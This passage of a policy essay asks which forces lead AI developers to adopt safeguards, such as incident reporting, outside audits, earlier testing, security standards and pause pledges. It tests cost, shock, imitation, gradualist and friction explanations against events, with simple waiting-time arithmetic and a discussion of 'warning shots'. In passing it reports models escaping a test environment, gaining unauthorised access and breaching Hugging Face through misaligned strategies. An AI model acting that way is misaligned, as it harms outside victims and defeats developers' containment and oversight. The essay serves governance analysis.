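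On a narrow version of the cost view, companies report only the incidents that outsiders would discover anyway. OpenAI's admission fits this version, because Hugging Face had announced the attack and called the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. But a day before that admission, OpenAI had revealed that another model had escaped its closed test environment, and in April Anthropic had disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access. If companies regularly reported such hidden incidents without a law requiring it, the narrow version would be wrong.

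The shock view predicts that legislators will lower the reporting threshold far enough to cover another breach like the one involving Hugging Face. That prediction would fail if a new law kept the existing threshold. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version the legislature first passed would have covered the breach, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it. If companies follow one another, one developer's regular reports should lead rivals to start their own within months, and continued silence from rivals would count against this explanation. A threshold that fell in several small steps would support the gradualist view. The friction view predicts a long wait and then a rule covering many kinds of incident at once.

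OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside audits in September 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported. The endorsement fits two explanations equally well, since a company may back a law because it expects something worse otherwise or because the law would spare it from going first. The two explanations would predict different things if the bill failed. The cost view predicts that OpenAI would then stop short of fully independent audits, and it would be wrong if OpenAI accepted them anyway. If OpenAI went ahead and its rivals did nothing for a year, the imitation view would be hard to defend. Since the bill is ready, the shock view predicts its adoption soon after the next serious breach, so another such breach followed by a year without audits would be strong evidence against that view. Gradualists expect today's embedded assessors to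 gain more freedom to publish, and then more authority. The friction view predicts a sudden jump to binding audits alongside unrelated reforms, so audits that arrived alone and in stages would contradict it.

Employees use new models for months before the public can, so checks before internal use would close a large gap. OpenAI says outside testing of its models finished only after a period of broad internal use. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The executives seem to have weighed the warning and put speed first, and the breach then made the downsides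 of that choice greater.

This request separates the explanations better than the other requests do because it has a known victim but is demanding to carry out. If developers respond mainly to the consequences of refusing, those that have had no such breach and face no new law should keep checking late, and thorough early checks at one of them would be evidence against this explanation. The shock and imitation explanations both predict that other developers will act because of what happened at OpenAI, and both would be wrong if only companies with breaches of their own changed. Gradualists predict testing that starts a little earlier with each model, while the friction explanation predicts a general overhaul after long neglect, so either pattern would count against the other explanation.

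Respondents in 2023 wanted security that would eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. The cost view implies that no company will go that far until a government pays for it or demands it. The shock view predicts rapid improvement after a publicly known theft of a leading model, and the imitation view predicts a joint pledge or a quick series of upgrades. All three views would be contradicted if a company reached this standard alone, with no theft and no outside demand. Friction predicts a plateau and then a sweeping upgrade, so steady progress from one security level to the next would favor gradualism instead. At present, outsiders could not tell which had happened, because companies disclose so little about how they protect models against theft that the Future of Life Institute did not try to grade it.

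Waiting for others matters most for a commitment to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. But according to the Future of Life Institute, all of these statements were conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms. In Granovetter's terms, each developer's threshold for pausing is that all its main rivals pause too, so nobody pauses even if everyone would prefer to. An unconditional pledge from one leading developer would refute this account. OpenAI's halt in August weakens it slightly because the company acted alone, but the halt was temporary and followed a breach.

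The cost view predicts that pledges will return only if a law or another measure penalizes companies for not making them, and it would be wrong if they returned without one. If shocks drive change, a deadly accident should restore the pledges within weeks, and an accident that produced none would count against this view. Gradualists have to explain why the recent steps have added conditions instead of removing them. Friction explains the least here because companies adopted the pledges early and then deliberately weakened them. It would gain support only if the pledges returned as part of a broad package, and would lose more if they returned alone.

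### The arithmetic of waiting

If a safeguard depends on events, the delay depends on how often they happen and how likely each is to lead to adoption. Suppose relevant events occur at random at an average rate of r a year, and each has an independent probability q of leading to adoption. Then:

expected wait = 1 / (r × q)

chance of adoption within t years = 1 − e^(−r × q × t)

The following figures are invented. The middle column might represent lawsuits over chatbots, and the right-hand column might represent a disaster on the scale that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

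| | Frequent, smaller events | Rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year (r) | 2 | 0.05 (one in twenty years) |
| Chance that each leads to adoption (q) | 25% | 80% |
| Expected wait | 2 years | 25 years |
| Chance of adoption within one year | 39% | 4% |
| Chance of adoption within five years | 92% | 18% |

The disaster is more than three times as persuasive as each smaller event, yet the expected wait is over twelve times as long. Better preparation also helps less when events are rare. If advocates could raise the chance of success from 25% to 50% for each smaller event, they would cut the expected wait from two years to one. Raising it from 80% to 100% for the disaster would cut the wait only from 25 years to 20, and the safeguard would still arrive after the disaster. Safeguards against rare disasters therefore need a trigger that does not depend on harm, such as a legal deadline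 or a capability threshold.

### Whether warning shots work

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that smaller accidents will shorten the wait. They call such an accident a warning shot, meaning an event that does limited harm but alerts people to a much greater danger. The LessWrong post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action.

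The optimistic case is that people care about the danger but aren't paying attention. *Warning shots*, a 2026 forum post, argues on these grounds that public statements by experts and lesser events like the Hugging Face incident can shift policy. But it also warns that a single AI incident could kill everyone and that nobody can count on a milder one coming first. Another post with the same main title cites the American reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, as proof that a shock can change institutions. However, the United States reacted by speeding up its own programme. Governments that read an AI accident as a sign of a rival's strength might likewise speed up their AI development.

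*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it a "fantasy" to think that a shock would bring the world to its senses. It says the reaction could be minimal or could backfire, and compares it with the handling of Covid-19. DeLeo and colleagues offer some support for the comparison, having found that Congress's early pandemic laws brought relief but little prevention.

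People may also get used to faults that have not yet caused a disaster, which a commenter on the forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* called "normalization of deviance". Investigators often find a string of ignored warnings after a major accident. In a similar account, an OpenAI employee told Booth that the breach looked like a big warning shot from outside, but "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

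This disagreement is about whether an ignored event makes the next one more or less likely to lead to adoption. If there are two events a year and each has a 25% chance of leading to adoption, adoption takes two years on average. If pressure accumulated, as in the friction view, and the chance rose with each event from 25% to 50%, 75% and then 100%, the average wait would fall to about 1.1 years. If people became habituated and the chance halved after each failure, the probability of adoption ever happening would be about 42%.

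Preparation may decide which of these happens. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster serves as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes getting politicians and military leaders to agree beforehand that a particular demonstration would show that action was needed. Such an agreement would work like a capability threshold for officials, though they could abandon it as easily as companies have weakened their own commitments.

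The Hugging Face incident shows that the safeguards needed after a breach depend on how the company explains it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security problem calls for tighter containment of the models, while misaligned strategies call for changes to how developers train them.

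The incident led OpenAI to slow some of its training and drew attention to bills already in Congress. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators were working on a safety bill prompted largely by another event, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. This supports the optimists' point that events without victims can draw attention. Anyone who counts only a worldwide halt as effective action would say the warning has failed so far.

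### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A security scare in October 2026 offers a further test. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a worldwide scramble to install them and an urgent warning from the US National Security Agency. Many operators took their sites offline, though *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) stressed that these shutdowns were precautions and not evidence of hacking.

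The PHP flaws got the sudden, widespread attention that the shock view requires, but they did not point clearly to a new rule for AI developers. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called them one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said that advanced AI had found them before attackers did. That account supports giving defenders more powerful models, though a critic could reply that the same abilities help attackers find the next flaw. The urgent remedy was to update PHP, which required nothing of AI developers.

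It is unclear whether any AI developer changed its rules because of the flaws. In the nine days after the PHP fixes, the main safety changes OpenAI announced were a reorganised Model Spec and limits on discussing weapons and past attacks, neither of which was about software flaws. OpenAI had already planned before October to restrict Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, so such restrictions can't count as a response. A developer could have tightened its safeguards without announcing it, but the chatbot cases suggest that companies usually publicise changes they are pressured to make.

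A lack of new rules would count against the simplest version of the shock view, in which any large enough event leads to new rules. It would fit the cost view, since the flaws did not obviously impose a penalty on any developer. A sharper test would come if attackers used an AI model to exploit such a flaw and a court made the model's developer pay part of the loss. If the cost view is right, other developers would then quickly add protections against this kind of misuse, even without another attack.
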